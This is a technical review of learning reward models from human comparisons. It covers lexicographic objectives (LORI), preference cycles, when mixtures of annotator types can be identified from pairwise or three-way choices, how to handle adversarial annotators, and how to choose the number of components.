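P(A over B) = Σ_i w_i(A, B) q_i(A, B)

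The weights add up to slightly less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that every objective ends in a tie.

To see how the weights move, add a response Z that scores 0.6 on accuracy and −2 on friendliness:

| Comparison | Accuracy decides | Chance it favours the first response | Friendliness decides | Chance it favours the first response | Neither decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 56.9% | 29.5% | 33.5% | 93.9% | 9.5% |
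| Z against X | 65.0% | 84.6% | 33.6% | 0.7% | 1.4% |

Accuracy is more often the deciding objective between Z and X because their accuracy scores are further apart. In a mixture over types, the weights are shares of the population, so they don't depend on the responses. MiCRo's weights can change with the prompt, but they are the same for every pair of responses to a given prompt.

### Two camps with opposite priorities

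LORI considers objectives in the same order for every comparison. Suppose that half of a chatbot's annotators put accuracy first and the other half put friendliness first. When they compare a very accurate, cold response with a very friendly, inaccurate one, their choices split evenly. LORI instead predicts that the accurate response will nearly always win if it ranks accuracy first, or that the friendly one will if it ranks friendliness first.

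LORI could still match the even split by learning other reward functions, under which the two responses are about equally good. Two groups with firm, opposing preferences would then look the same as indifferent annotators. Panel data, which records repeated choices by the same people, can distinguish these cases. But annotator identifiers wouldn't improve LORI's fit, because its formula treats one person's choices as independent of each other.

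Hüyük and colleagues allow the data to come from a population of experts, clinicians or patients, but they treat disagreement within that population as randomness in the choices, much as in the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

Opposite priorities are easier for LORI to handle when the data include the factor that determines them. In one of the paper's simulations, clinicians' main priority switched between shrinking the tumour and avoiding side effects at a patient age of about 40. LORI could estimate where the switch happened because its reward functions could depend on age. It couldn't have done this if the priorities had depended on an unrecorded trait of the clinician.

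Ranked lists and groups of people can also be combined. *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2008) describes a method that finds hidden clusters of people and estimates a separate ranked list for each, and applies it to data from a television manufacturer. The method ranks attributes that the analyst already knows, while LORI also has to learn the reward functions. A model that learned both the reward functions and a separate ranking for each cluster would suit the two camps better than LORI does, but it would have more to estimate.

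### A cycle that no single reward can produce

The three responses above come from an example by Hüyük and colleagues, who used the points (−0.6, 2), (0, 0) and (0.6, −2) to show that two ranked objectives can do something that one reward function can't. These are the probabilities that the first response in each pair wins:

| Comparison | LORI's formula alone | With leftover ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
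| X over Y | 0.483 | 0.531 |
| Y over Z | 0.483 | 0.531 |
| Z over X | 0.552 | 0.559 |

With the ties split, people usually choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The accuracy gaps between X and Y and between Y and Z are small, so friendliness often decides those comparisons. The accuracy gap between Z and X is twice as large, so accuracy decides that comparison.

A single reward function can't produce this cycle. It would need r(X) > r(Y), r(Y) > r(Z) and r(Z) > r(X), and the first two inequalities rule out the third. (Hüyük and colleagues report that all three probabilities exceed 0.5, but that is true only after splitting the ties. Without the split, X still beats Y more often than it loses, so the cycle remains.)

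A mixture over people can produce a cycle too. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, give an example with three equal groups, which in our notation rank the responses X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Each person is consistent, but two thirds of the population prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X.

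But the strength of such a cycle is limited. Anyone with a consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three preferences in the cycle, so in any mixture of consistent people, the three probabilities add up to at most 2. A Bradley–Terry choice is equivalent to adding random noise to each reward and picking the option with the larger total. Each draw of the noise gives a consistent ranking, so the limit also holds for mixtures of Bradley–Terry models.

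The probabilities in the table add up to only 1.62, so a mixture could produce them as well. If both α's rise from 1 to 10, LORI's probabilities become 0.98, 0.98 and 0.88, which add up to 2.84, and no mixture of reward functions can produce that total. Pooled choices can therefore distinguish a ranked list from a mixture if the cycle is strong enough, but either could produce a weak cycle like the one in the paper.

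The thresholds make the cycle possible. A strict ranked list never cycles, and if its objectives take only a few values, a single reward function can reproduce it. For three objectives scored from 0 to 9, weights of 100, 10 and 1 work, because no lead on the lower objectives can make up for one point on a higher one.

With continuous scores, no finite weight is large enough. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) describes Hausner's 1954 theorem, which explains when a ranked list is needed. Ordinary utility theory assumes that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some gamble between p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner dropped this assumption, kept the rest, and got a list of utilities in strict order of priority. The paper applies the theorem to an outcome so unsafe that any chance of it makes an option worse than every safe alternative. LORI's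 thresholds are less strict, but they lose the consistency that Hausner's theorem preserves.

### Do people choose this way?

The psychologist Amos Tversky studied choices with thresholds long before LORI. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives the example of an employer who hires the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within three points of each other, in which case the employer hires the more experienced one. This is a sensible way to deal with an unreliable test, but it can lead to cyclic preferences.

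Tversky then asked students to choose between gambles in which a higher chance of winning came with a smaller prize. He screened 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to cycle. Most of the eight tended to choose the larger prize when the chances were close and the higher chance when the chances were far apart. By his statistical test, five of the eight had significantly inconsistent preferences.

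Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the same gambles to hundreds of people without screening them first, and very few repeated an inconsistent pattern when asked again. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications and were more favourable to him. But a model that weighs chances against prizes still fitted significantly better than one with a threshold for about a fifth of the participants. So a person whose choices really do cycle may still be making trade-offs.

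Ranked lists may describe shopping choices better than gambling choices. *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants* (Jedidi and Kohli, 2007) found that two thirds of participants in a study of personal computer preferences used some kind of lexicographic rule, though only one in five used the standard one. Results vary so much between tasks that a developer should test a ranked list on their own data before relying on it.

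### Simulated cancer treatment

Hüyük and colleagues first tested LORI on simulated cancer patients. Treatment shrinks the tumour but also lowers the white blood cell count. The simulated experts' first objective was to keep the average count at 5 or above, and their second was to keep the tumour small:

r_1 = min(5, average white blood cell count)

r_2 = −(average tumour volume)

The researchers generated 1,000 courses of treatment, each with 20 time steps, from clinicians who chose at random half the time and optimally the other half. They then drew 1,000 pairs of courses and used LORI's own formula to simulate which course in each pair an expert would prefer.

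The paper compares LORI with T-REX, which fits a single reward function to the same comparisons, and with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers one from the clinicians' behaviour. The last column shows how often the experts would prefer the outcome of a policy trained on the learned rewards to that of the original clinicians. The ± figures are error bars over five repetitions.

| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Error in predicted probabilities | Policy preferred to the clinicians' |
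|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning | 88.1% ± 0.95 | 0.323 ± 0.005 | 65.6% ± 1.1 |
| T-REX, one reward | 89.1% ± 0.61 | 0.214 ± 0.007 | 65.7% ± 1.2 |
| LORI, two rewards | 92.4% ± 2.71 | 0.103 ± 0.089 | 71.5% ± 3.8 |
| True optimal policy | – | – | 75.1% ± 1.3 |

LORI had the best averages, but its 3.3-point lead in accuracy is only a little larger than its error bar. Its results also varied much more than the other methods', probably because the fitting procedure found a good solution in some of the five repetitions and a poor one in others. In a direct comparison, the experts preferred LORI's policy to T-REX's 68.9% of the time, with an error bar of 15 points.

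The comparison also gave LORI an advantage unrelated to ranking. Its reward functions could level off at a learned maximum, as the true r_1 does at 5, while T-REX had to use a plain weighted sum. Some of LORI's lead may therefore come from this cap. A fairer test would have given T-REX a cap too, or used the same flexible network for both methods.

A second experiment used a single true reward, a weighted sum of cell count and tumour volume. LORI still fitted two reward functions and reached an accuracy of 96.9% ± 0.32, compared with 97.0% ± 0.21 for T-REX. The unnecessary second objective did not noticeably reduce its accuracy, which is reassuring for a developer who doesn't know whether one is needed.

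### Who gets the liver

The other main experiment used real liver transplant decisions from the United States. When a donated liver went to one patient, Hüyük and colleagues treated this as a preference for that patient over every other waiting patient. The data for 2019 covered 3,942 livers and 4,070 patients, which produced 2,450,718 such preferences.

They described each possible match by two numbers, both estimated with standard survival models. Benefit is the number of extra days the patient would live with the transplant. Need is minus the number of days they would live without it, so a sicker patient has a higher need. The single reward function was

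r = 0.0086 · benefit + 0.0137 · need

which makes one day of need worth about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference. LORI instead learned

r_1 = 0.0001 · benefit + 0.0139 · need, with ε_1 = 0.8944

r_2 = 0.0562 · benefit + 0.0002 · need, with ε_2 = 1.8830

The first objective is almost entirely need, and the second is almost entirely benefit. Dividing the first threshold by the weight on need gives about 64 days. Hüyük and colleagues conclude that once the difference in need exceeds about 65 days, no difference in benefit can outweigh it. This fits the allocation system, which offers livers to patients according to a score of how sick they are. Doctors may then turn down an offer and wait for a more suitable organ.

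They go further and say the sicker patient is guaranteed to get the liver, but the fitted model doesn't imply that. At the threshold, the sicker patient has only a 50% chance of being chosen on need. If the difference is 100 days and the other patient would benefit far more, the sicker patient gets the liver about 62% of the time. "Any" benefit is also a slight exaggeration, because benefit has a small weight in r_1. A ten-year advantage in benefit would move the 65-day threshold to roughly 90 days.

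The 2.45 million preferences also contain less information than their number suggests. They come from fewer than 4,000 allocations, with about 620 comparisons per liver, and every comparison for a given liver has the same winner. Hüyük and colleagues don't report how well either model predicts allocations, so the experiment shows that LORI can describe the policy plausibly, but not that it does so more accurately than a constant trade-off. Hüyük has published the code, but anyone repeating the liver study has to obtain the transplant data separately.

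### Why a short list may be enough

Hüyük and colleagues argue that LORI needs few objectives, even if the decision-maker has many. An objective matters only when all the higher ones are tied. If each objective ends in a tie 40% of the time, the second is considered in 40% of decisions, the third in 16%, the fourth in 6.4% and the tenth in fewer than one in 3,000.

One test of LORI used a simulated agent with ten ranked objectives and fitted lists of one to ten reward functions to 10,000 comparisons. The error in the predicted probabilities fell sharply up to three functions, fell more slowly up to seven, and then stopped falling. The last three objectives mattered so rarely that noise in the data hid their effect.

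The list can be shorter when the higher objectives tie less often. If each objective tied 90% of the time, the tenth would still be considered in 39% of decisions. The argument for a short list also concerns average predictive accuracy, so it doesn't show that the omitted objectives are unimportant in the rare cases where they would determine the choice.

The argument doesn't apply to groups of people. A group that makes up 5% of annotators makes 5% of the choices no matter what everyone else prefers, so a small group doesn't disappear from the data the way a low-priority objective does.

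### Later work supplies the order by hand

In the healthcare experiments, LORI had to learn at most a few numbers for each of two objectives. The researchers chose the features, such as tumour volume or days of survival. LORI's formula would also work with neural networks that read text. However, several later methods for ranked objectives have the developer decide the order of the objectives instead of inferring it.

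*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced HERON, in which a person ranks measurements such as queue length and waiting time at traffic lights. HERON compares two outcomes on the top measurement and moves down the list if they differ by no more than a margin, which the researchers set to one standard deviation. It then trains an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on the resulting labels. In a traffic simulation, policies trained with HERON beat those trained on weighted sums of the same measurements. But margins can produce cycles, as they do in LORI, and HERON's single reward function can't represent these cycles.

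For language models, safety usually comes before helpfulness. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) includes a "safe-first" baseline that uses the helpfulness label when both responses are harmless and the harmlessness label otherwise.

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) has the language model score its own responses, then builds training pairs in which the more harmless response is preferred and helpfulness breaks ties. On one set of safety-related prompts, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness score from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14, as judged by GPT-4o.

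However, SPA's training loss partly undoes the ranking. It gives each pair a weight that grows with the difference between the two responses' total scores, harmlessness plus helpfulness. Suppose one response scores 9 for harmlessness and 5 for helpfulness, and another scores 7 for both. The first is clearly better under the ranking, but both totals are 14, so the pair gets a weight of zero. The pairs with the most weight have one response that is better on both objectives, so the order of priority makes no difference to them.

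## Can the separate reward functions be recovered from comparisons?

A developer who runs EM with K components always gets K reward functions and K population shares, even when very different reward functions and shares would fit the choices equally well. A model is identifiable if only one set of parameters could have produced the observed choice probabilities. If a mixture isn't identifiable, more comparisons of the same kind won't show which parameters are right.

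Some ambiguities are harmless. A mixture still describes the same population if two components swap labels along with their shares, or if one group is split into two identical ones. Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change its choices, though the constant would matter if a developer later compared reward levels across groups. An ambiguity is harmful when two different populations make the same choices.

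### What anonymous comparisons reveal

Most of the theory assumes linear rewards, so a person with weights β picks A over B with probability σ(xᵀβ), where x is the difference between the two responses' features. The mixing distribution G describes how β varies across the population. From anonymous data, or from one choice per person, an analyst can learn only the pooled rate

p(x) = ∫ σ(xᵀβ) dG(β)

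which is the average of everyone's choice probabilities. Since σ(t) = ½ + ½ tanh(t/2), this is the same as

2p(x) − 1 = ∫ tanh(xᵀβ/2) dG(β)

The function tanh is odd, meaning that tanh(−t) = −tanh(t), so a person with weights −β cancels out a person with weights β on every pair. Chidambaram and colleagues use this to prove that one binary choice per person does not identify G. If half the population has weights β and half has −β, every pair splits evenly, whatever β is, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

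The same cancellation happens when the camps are unequal. Suppose 60% of annotators have weights β and 40% have −β, like the groups that wanted blunt and cautious answers. In another population, 20% have weights β and the other 80% are indifferent. On a pair where σ(xᵀβ) = 0.9, the shares choosing the first response are

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The populations match on every other pair too, because both formulas simplify to 0.4 + 0.2σ(xᵀβ). But a chatbot trained to satisfy β would displease 40% of the first population and nobody in the second.

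The indifferent 80% could also be two camps of 40% with weights γ and −γ, where γ describes a dispute about something else. Anonymous comparisons would still look the same, so they can't show how many groups there are or what the groups disagree about. But all these populations have the same average weights, 0.2β, so the ambiguity matters less to a developer who needs only the average.

Annotator identifiers separate the 60/40 population from the mostly indifferent one. If each person answers the same question twice, the shares who pick the first response both times are

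0.6 × 0.9² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.49

0.2 × 0.9² + 0.8 × 0.5² ≈ 0.36

### Two theorems that seem to conflict

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that binary comparisons cannot distinguish some populations from others, and concluded that such comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient" for learning diverse preferences, however large the dataset. A few months later, Li, Zhang and Bing (2026), in *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions*, proved that one binary choice per person can identify the mixture for a large class of populations. Both theorems are correct, and they are consistent because this class excludes the indistinguishable populations.

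Li, Zhang and Bing require a finite number of groups, with weights of bounded size, such that no two groups' weights add up to zero. They also apply this last condition to each group paired with itself, which rules out an indifferent group (β = 0). If the true population satisfies these conditions, no other population with weights within the same bound produces the same choice rates, even if it has infinitely many groups or includes two whose weights add up to zero.

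First, the proof uses the fact that p(x) is analytic, so its values for small x determine its values everywhere. Second, the power series of tanh contains every odd power and no even ones, so two populations with the same choice rates must have the same average of (uᵀβ)^k for every direction u and every odd k. Third, if the weights are bounded, these averages determine the share of people at each β minus the share at −β.

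The third step is to count people. If no group is indifferent or has an exact opposite, the net shares add up to 1. A rival population needs all its members to match those shares, so none are left to form opposing groups that cancel out. In the 60/40 population, the net share of β is only 0.2, which accounts for 20% of people. The other 80% could be any combination of groups that cancels out.

The condition allows two groups to want opposite things as long as one feels more strongly. For example, a population with 60% at β and 40% at −2β is identifiable. Li, Zhang and Bing also allow more groups than features, which a 2021 result by Auder and colleagues did not. Related uniqueness results for sums of tanh functions go back to Sussmann in 1992, but they apply only when comparing populations with finitely many groups.

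The theorem also requires the feature differences x to be bounded and to vary continuously in every direction around zero, so that the data include pairs that differ slightly in any combination of features. The choice of pairs can't depend on the annotator's type. A real dataset has a finite number of pairs, and a language model may describe each response with thousands of features, so developers can expect to meet these conditions only roughly.

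This result is of limited comfort to a developer worried about polarisation, because it does not cover groups with exactly opposed preferences, which are the hardest to design a shared chatbot for.

### Nearly opposed groups

Groups with exactly opposite weights are probably rare. The groups in the earlier example come close, with weights of (3, 0.1) and (−3, 0.1) on directness and cheerfulness. The theorem only just applies to them, because their weights add up to (0, 0.2), which is close to zero.

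Li, Zhang and Bing also study how errors in the choice rates affect the estimated groups. Their error bound gets worse as two groups approach exact opposition. In one of their examples, responses differ on a single feature, and the difference is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Half the population gives the feature a weight of 1 + ε and half gives it −1 + ε. The root-mean-square difference between this population's choice rates and those of a completely indifferent population is at most ε/(4√3), or 1.4 percentage points when ε = 0.1.

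A population in which everyone has a weight of 0.087 comes even closer to matching the two camps at 1.1 and −0.9. The choice rates of the two populations never differ by more than about 0.2 percentage points, and the root-mean-square difference is about 0.08 percentage points. An analyst would need roughly three million comparisons to tell them apart reliably, even knowing that they were the only possibilities. Li, Zhang and Bing show that, with two features and no limit on the number of groups in the rival population, the error bound can worsen faster than any fixed power of the distance from exact opposition.

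The two populations are easier to tell apart when the responses differ more. At x = 5, nearly everyone in the opposed camps chooses the response their camp prefers, so together the camps choose the first response 50.3% of the time. The population with a weight of 0.087 chooses it 60.7% of the time.

A developer can also make a dispute more visible in anonymous data by including pairs of responses that differ in both a disputed quality and one that everybody values. Suppose two camps of equal size put weights of 3 and −3 on directness, and both put a weight of 3 on accuracy. If one answer is more accurate by one unit and equally direct, 95% of people choose it. If it is also one unit more direct, nearly everyone in the first camp chooses it, but the second camp splits evenly, so the total falls to 75%. In a population that didn't care about directness, the total would stay at 95%.

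### Choosing among three responses

Economists faced this problem before chatbot developers did, because they often want to know how tastes vary among shoppers who each buy one product. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2012) proved in *The random coefficients logit model is identified* that choices among several products can determine the whole distribution of tastes, assuming each person chooses an option with probability proportional to e^r, as in the Plackett–Luce model. Chidambaram and colleagues apply the theorem to language models and recommend asking annotators to choose from three responses instead of two.

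The theorem requires at least three options and features that vary over a region around zero. People's weights must be independent of the features they see. The distribution of weights also can't have tails so extreme that its moments (averages of powers of the weights) fail to determine it. Normal and uniform distributions meet this last condition. The population can include opposed or indifferent groups.

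A middle option shows why the third response helps. Suppose people with weights β give three responses rewards of 2.2, 0 and −2.2, so that they choose the better of any two neighbours 90% of the time. People with weights −β give them the reverse. These are the results for the two populations that pairs couldn't separate:

| Response | 60% β, 40% −β | 20% β, 80% indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of 2.2 under β | 53.8% | 44.5% |
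| Reward of 0 | 9.9% | 28.6% |
| Reward of −2.2 under β | 36.3% | 26.9% |

With two options, reversing someone's weights swaps the two choice probabilities, so opposed camps can together produce the same choices as indifferent people. With three options, the choices differ because both camps avoid the middle response, while indifferent people choose it a third of the time.

This inference depends heavily on the model of individual choice. The middle response might also do badly because it is bland. If the model's features omit blandness, an analyst could mistake a shared dislike of bland responses for two groups with opposing preferences.

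### A test with simulated personalities

Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-option choices on 990 phrases such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. They simulated users with three personalities. P1 had trait weights of (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), P2 had the same weights with the signs reversed, and P3 had (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). These personalities made up 30%, 30% and 40% of the users. Each user made one choice from either two or three phrases.

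With two phrases, P1 and P2 cancel out, so the choices contain information only about P3. The single DPO model's accuracy fits this prediction:

| Method | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single DPO model | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| K-means, then DPO, two options | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| K-means, then DPO, three options | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
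| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| DPO with true personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option raised EM-DPO's accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 points for P2, but lowered it by 1.7 points for P3. Even with three options, EM-DPO was far less accurate than the models that were given each user's personality. This experiment had neither the unlimited data nor the perfect fit under which identifiability guarantees the right answer.

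The gains may also be partly noise. P1 and P2 have opposite preferences, so if the test used pairs, a single model's accuracies for them should add up to about 100%. They add up to 104.4%, which suggests errors of a few percentage points.

A choice from three phrases also gives more information than a choice from two, since it shows that the user prefers one phrase to two others. That extra information, rather than identifiability, could explain some of the improvement. K-means, which groups users by their text and doesn't use the choice model, also improved slightly with three options. A more direct test would be to keep adding users to the two-option version. If the theory is right, accuracy for P1 and P2 should stay low however many users are added.

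### Rankings of a few fixed responses

Fox and colleagues' theorem relies on features that vary across sets of options. If everyone judges the same few responses, and each type can assign them any rewards, even complete rankings may not identify the types.

Suppose annotators rank responses A, B and C, and nobody has a preference between B and C. These two populations produce the same rankings equally often:

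| | Larger group | Smaller group | A first | A second | A third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 70%, rank A first 40% of the time | 30%, rank A first 80% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Population 2 | 80%, rank A first 60% of the time | 20%, rank A first 20% of the time | 52.0% | 29.3% | 18.7% |

*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models is not identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options, and the example follows its construction. The types there differ only in how much they like one option, so that option's position is the only informative part of a ranking. With so few positions, different mixtures of types can produce the same ranking frequencies.

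Four options are enough to identify a mixture of two types. Zhao, Piech and Xia conjecture that 2k options are enough for any number of types k. They prove a weaker guarantee, generic identifiability, under which some mixtures may be ambiguous but a randomly chosen one almost certainly is not. This guarantee holds for m ≥ 6 options and up to ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋! types, which allows two types with six options, six types with eight, and 24 types with ten.

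In 2008, Gormley and Murphy fitted four types to the votes in an Irish election with five candidates and interpreted them as voting blocs. Neither guarantee covers four types with five candidates, so Zhao, Piech and Xia warn that a different set of blocs might fit the votes equally well. The good fit doesn't rule this out, but they don't show that such a set exists.

Annotators don't always have to rank every option. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that, with four or more options, two types are identifiable if the data contain people's top picks from sets of two, three and four options.

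Pairs alone are much less informative. Two types with unrestricted rewards for four responses have seven unknowns (three reward differences each, plus a share), but four responses form only six pairs. Adding responses eventually produces more pairs than unknowns, but two types with opposite rewards cancel each other out however many responses there are.

### Two answers from the same person

Panel data offer another way to recover the reward functions. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that a person's log-odds on a pair equal xᵀβ. If an analyst knew one person's choice probabilities on as many independent pairs as there are features, they could solve a linear system for that person's β. But a reward model may have thousands of features, while the median annotator in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons. Each comparison also records only one choice, not the probability needed for the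 calculation.

It is much easier to learn the distribution of β than to learn it for each person. Under the feature conditions of Li, Zhang and Bing, two answers per annotator are enough in principle. If the same person compares pairs with feature differences x and y, the dataset also shows how often the two answers go together, which depends on

∫ tanh(xᵀβ/2) tanh(yᵀβ/2) dG(β)

Reversing β changes the sign of both factors, so their product stays the same. Contributions from people with opposite preferences therefore add up instead of cancelling out. When both questions have σ(xᵀβ) = 0.9, this quantity is 0.64 for the 60/40 population and 0.128 for the mostly indifferent one. Pairs of answers provide the even moments of β that single answers do not. Together, the odd and even moments determine any distribution of bounded weights.

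This argument assumes that a person's answers are independent once β is known. Someone who remembers an earlier answer and repeats it would look more decided than they are, so two different questions are safer than the same one asked twice. (Response times are another possible clue to how strongly someone feels.)

Developers who use data without annotator identifiers, such as HH-RLHF, have to assume that no groups are opposed or indifferent. Even with identifiers, two answers per person are weak evidence of which group an annotator belongs to, and developers may need many annotators to estimate the groups accurately.

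### Different goals or different amounts of noise

Suppose a person chooses A over B with probability σ([r(A) − r(B)]/λ), where the temperature λ measures how random their choices are. Doubling both r and λ leaves this probability unchanged, so without a further assumption, no number of comparisons can distinguish someone with strong preferences who chooses carelessly from someone with mild preferences who chooses carefully.

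A mixture model can fit this difference in care as a difference in goals. If careful annotators choose the better response 95% of the time and careless ones choose it 73% of the time, their fitted reward gaps will be about 3 and 1. EM may then return two types, although both groups want the same thing. If the two components' rewards are nearly proportional, this may have happened.

*TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) models goals and noise separately, using recorded sequences of actions instead of comparisons. It combines each of K reward functions with each of H temperatures. It gives all the reward functions the same overall size to remove the ambiguity of scale, so the temperature has to account for any difference in consistency.

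With this rule, a known environment and linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues prove that long enough sequences identify the reward functions, the temperatures and the share of each combination, provided that every state can be reached from every other. Sequences of 2KH|S| − 1 actions are long enough, where |S| is the number of states. For the 80-square grid in their simulations, this formula gives 639 actions with two reward functions and two temperatures, though shorter sequences may also work.

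When each sequence had only ten actions, adding more sequences improved the reward estimates but hardly improved the classification of individual sequences. Longer sequences improved both. Annotators who make only a few choices each are hard to classify for the same reason.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that a mixture with one shared temperature can't reproduce their model, even with KH components. This result depends on requiring all reward functions to have the same size. The mixtures in earlier sections don't require this, so they can represent a careful group and a careless group with the same goals by giving the careful group larger rewards. They would fit the choices well, but they would represent the shared goals as two separate reward functions.

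In simulations with two reward functions and two temperatures, using separate temperatures raised the log-likelihood by a median of about 0.002 per action. Over 1,000 actions, that makes a typical sequence nearly nine times as probable as it is under the shared-temperature model. The shared-temperature model also had to follow the equal-size rule, so the comparison is weak evidence of how an ordinary mixture would have done.

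Calling apparently random behavior "noise" can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues fitted their model to 140 autumn migrations by 79 white storks and found four reward functions and three temperatures. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that headed southwest, and older birds to one that stayed in the north. Within each group, birds with higher temperatures moved less regularly but tended to be farther ahead on the route. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the birds in front may have been searching for rising air, which the others could then use. Their apparently random movements may therefore have had a purpose that the reward functions didn't include, and the same may be true of an annotator's apparently random choices.

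### Dissenters and adversaries

An annotator with opposite values can also look like someone who deliberately gives wrong answers. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, introduce a method for learning from several experts, some of whom may be adversaries. All experts share one reward function R, and expert k has a trust value α_k:

P(expert k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k [R(A) − R(B)])

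The method follows the expert's answers when α_k is positive, gives them little weight when α_k is near zero, and reverses them when α_k is negative. The 60/40 population fits this model exactly, with α = 1 for the majority and α = −1 for the minority.

Reversing the signs of R and every α_k leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues prove that, if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, the choices determine R and every α_k up to an additive constant in R and this kind of rescaling. With annotator identifiers, we can therefore tell that two groups are opposed, but not which group is honest.

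The method settles the question by majority. It starts with a reward of zero and equal trust in everyone, so the first updates follow the more numerous side, and later updates reinforce that choice. Hosseini and colleagues measured how often the learned reward pointed in the right direction in 200 simulated runs:

| Experts | Starting from zero reward | Starting from a large random reward |
|---|---|---|
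| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 adversarial | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 adversarial | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten experts, the zero start succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered adversarial ones. It did about as well as chance when the two groups were equal in number, and it learned the reversed reward when adversarial experts were the majority. The simulated experts judged separate sets of trajectories, so the overlap the theorem requires was missing. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the success to the shared reward model, which connects the experts' answers during training, but they say this is not an identifiability guarantee.

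Reversing an adversary's answers makes sense in their robot tasks, where the researchers know the true reward, but it could do serious harm if people sincerely disagree. In the 60/40 population, the method would treat the minority as adversaries and count their answers as support for the responses they oppose. On the pair with a 58% majority, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate a reward gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.3. After the reversal, the first response would get 90% of the choices, and the gap would rise to about 2.2. The chatbot would then train on the majority's preferences as if nobody disagreed.

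Questions with uncontroversial answers can help separate dissenters from adversaries. A person who prefers cautious answers should still choose the answer that names the right capital city, while someone who reverses every judgement will choose the wrong one. These questions won't identify an annotator who is dishonest only about the disputed topic.

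## How many objectives are there, and do people fall into groups at all?

A developer who fits a mixture has to choose K, the number of components. They can't choose it by comparing how well each mixture fits the training data, because the best fit never gets worse as K rises. A larger mixture is equivalent to a smaller one when the extra components have a share of zero.

It's also possible that no value of K is right. Tastes may vary continuously, as height does, with no gaps that divide people into groups.

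### Too few components, or too many

Imagine that 45% of annotators want blunt answers, 45% want cautious ones, and 10% care only about cheerfulness. With K = 2, the likeliest fit gives one component to each of the large camps and divides the cheerful tenth between them. Take two answers that differ only in cheerfulness, where the cheerful tenth would choose the more cheerful one 95% of the time and everyone else is indifferent. The mixture predicts that everybody will choose it 54.5% of the time. A strong preference in a few people has become a faint one in all of them. (LORI's argument for a short list of objectives doesn't carry over to groups like this one.)

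With too many components, each has less data to learn from. PRISM has 27,172 comparisons from 1,500 people, so with K = 20 the average component would have to learn its reward function from 75 people and about 1,360 comparisons. Surplus components may also split the blunt camp into two near-copies, which does little harm to the predictions but is easy to mistake for a real difference between people. They may also separate careful annotators from careless ones, or group people who happened to make the same mistakes.

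For prediction alone, using too few components can be worse than using too many. Li, Zhang and Bing ran EM with six components on simulated populations with between two and 20 types. It predicted choice rates about as well as EM with the correct number when there were six types or fewer, but its error grew steadily as the number of types rose beyond six. Extra components are sometimes harmful, though. In an experiment that the next section describes, EM did worse with more than two.

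### Held-out choices

The most direct way to choose K is to fit the mixture with several values and compare how well each predicts choices left out of the training data. The developer can leave out some of each annotator's comparisons, which tests whether a person's other choices help to predict them, or leave out whole annotators, which tests how well the mixture works for new people. In the second case, the developer has to estimate each new person's type from a few of their choices before predicting the rest.

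This method selects the K that predicts best, which need not be the number of groups. Li, Zhang and Bing simulated populations with eight types and used cross-validation to select 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 components. The selected K was at least 16 in 47 of 50 runs with three features and in 46 of 50 runs with 50 features. Some of those components may have had a share of zero, but a developer who took K as the number of groups would have overcounted by a factor of two or more in those runs.

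### Why BIC is on weaker ground with mixtures

Another approach charges a price for every parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) selects the model with the lowest value of

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

where L is the maximised likelihood, p is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. A mixture of K linear reward functions with d features has Kd weights and K − 1 free shares, so each new component adds d + 1 parameters.

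The BIC penalty is very large for reward models with many features. With 2,880 features, as in the simulation by Aouad and colleagues, and as many comparisons as PRISM has, a second component would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 14,700. Predicting every choice in PRISM by coin toss gives a log-likelihood of only −18,800. BIC would therefore almost always choose K = 1, even if the annotators were deeply divided. It is also unclear what n should be, since panel data contain many comparisons but far fewer independent people.

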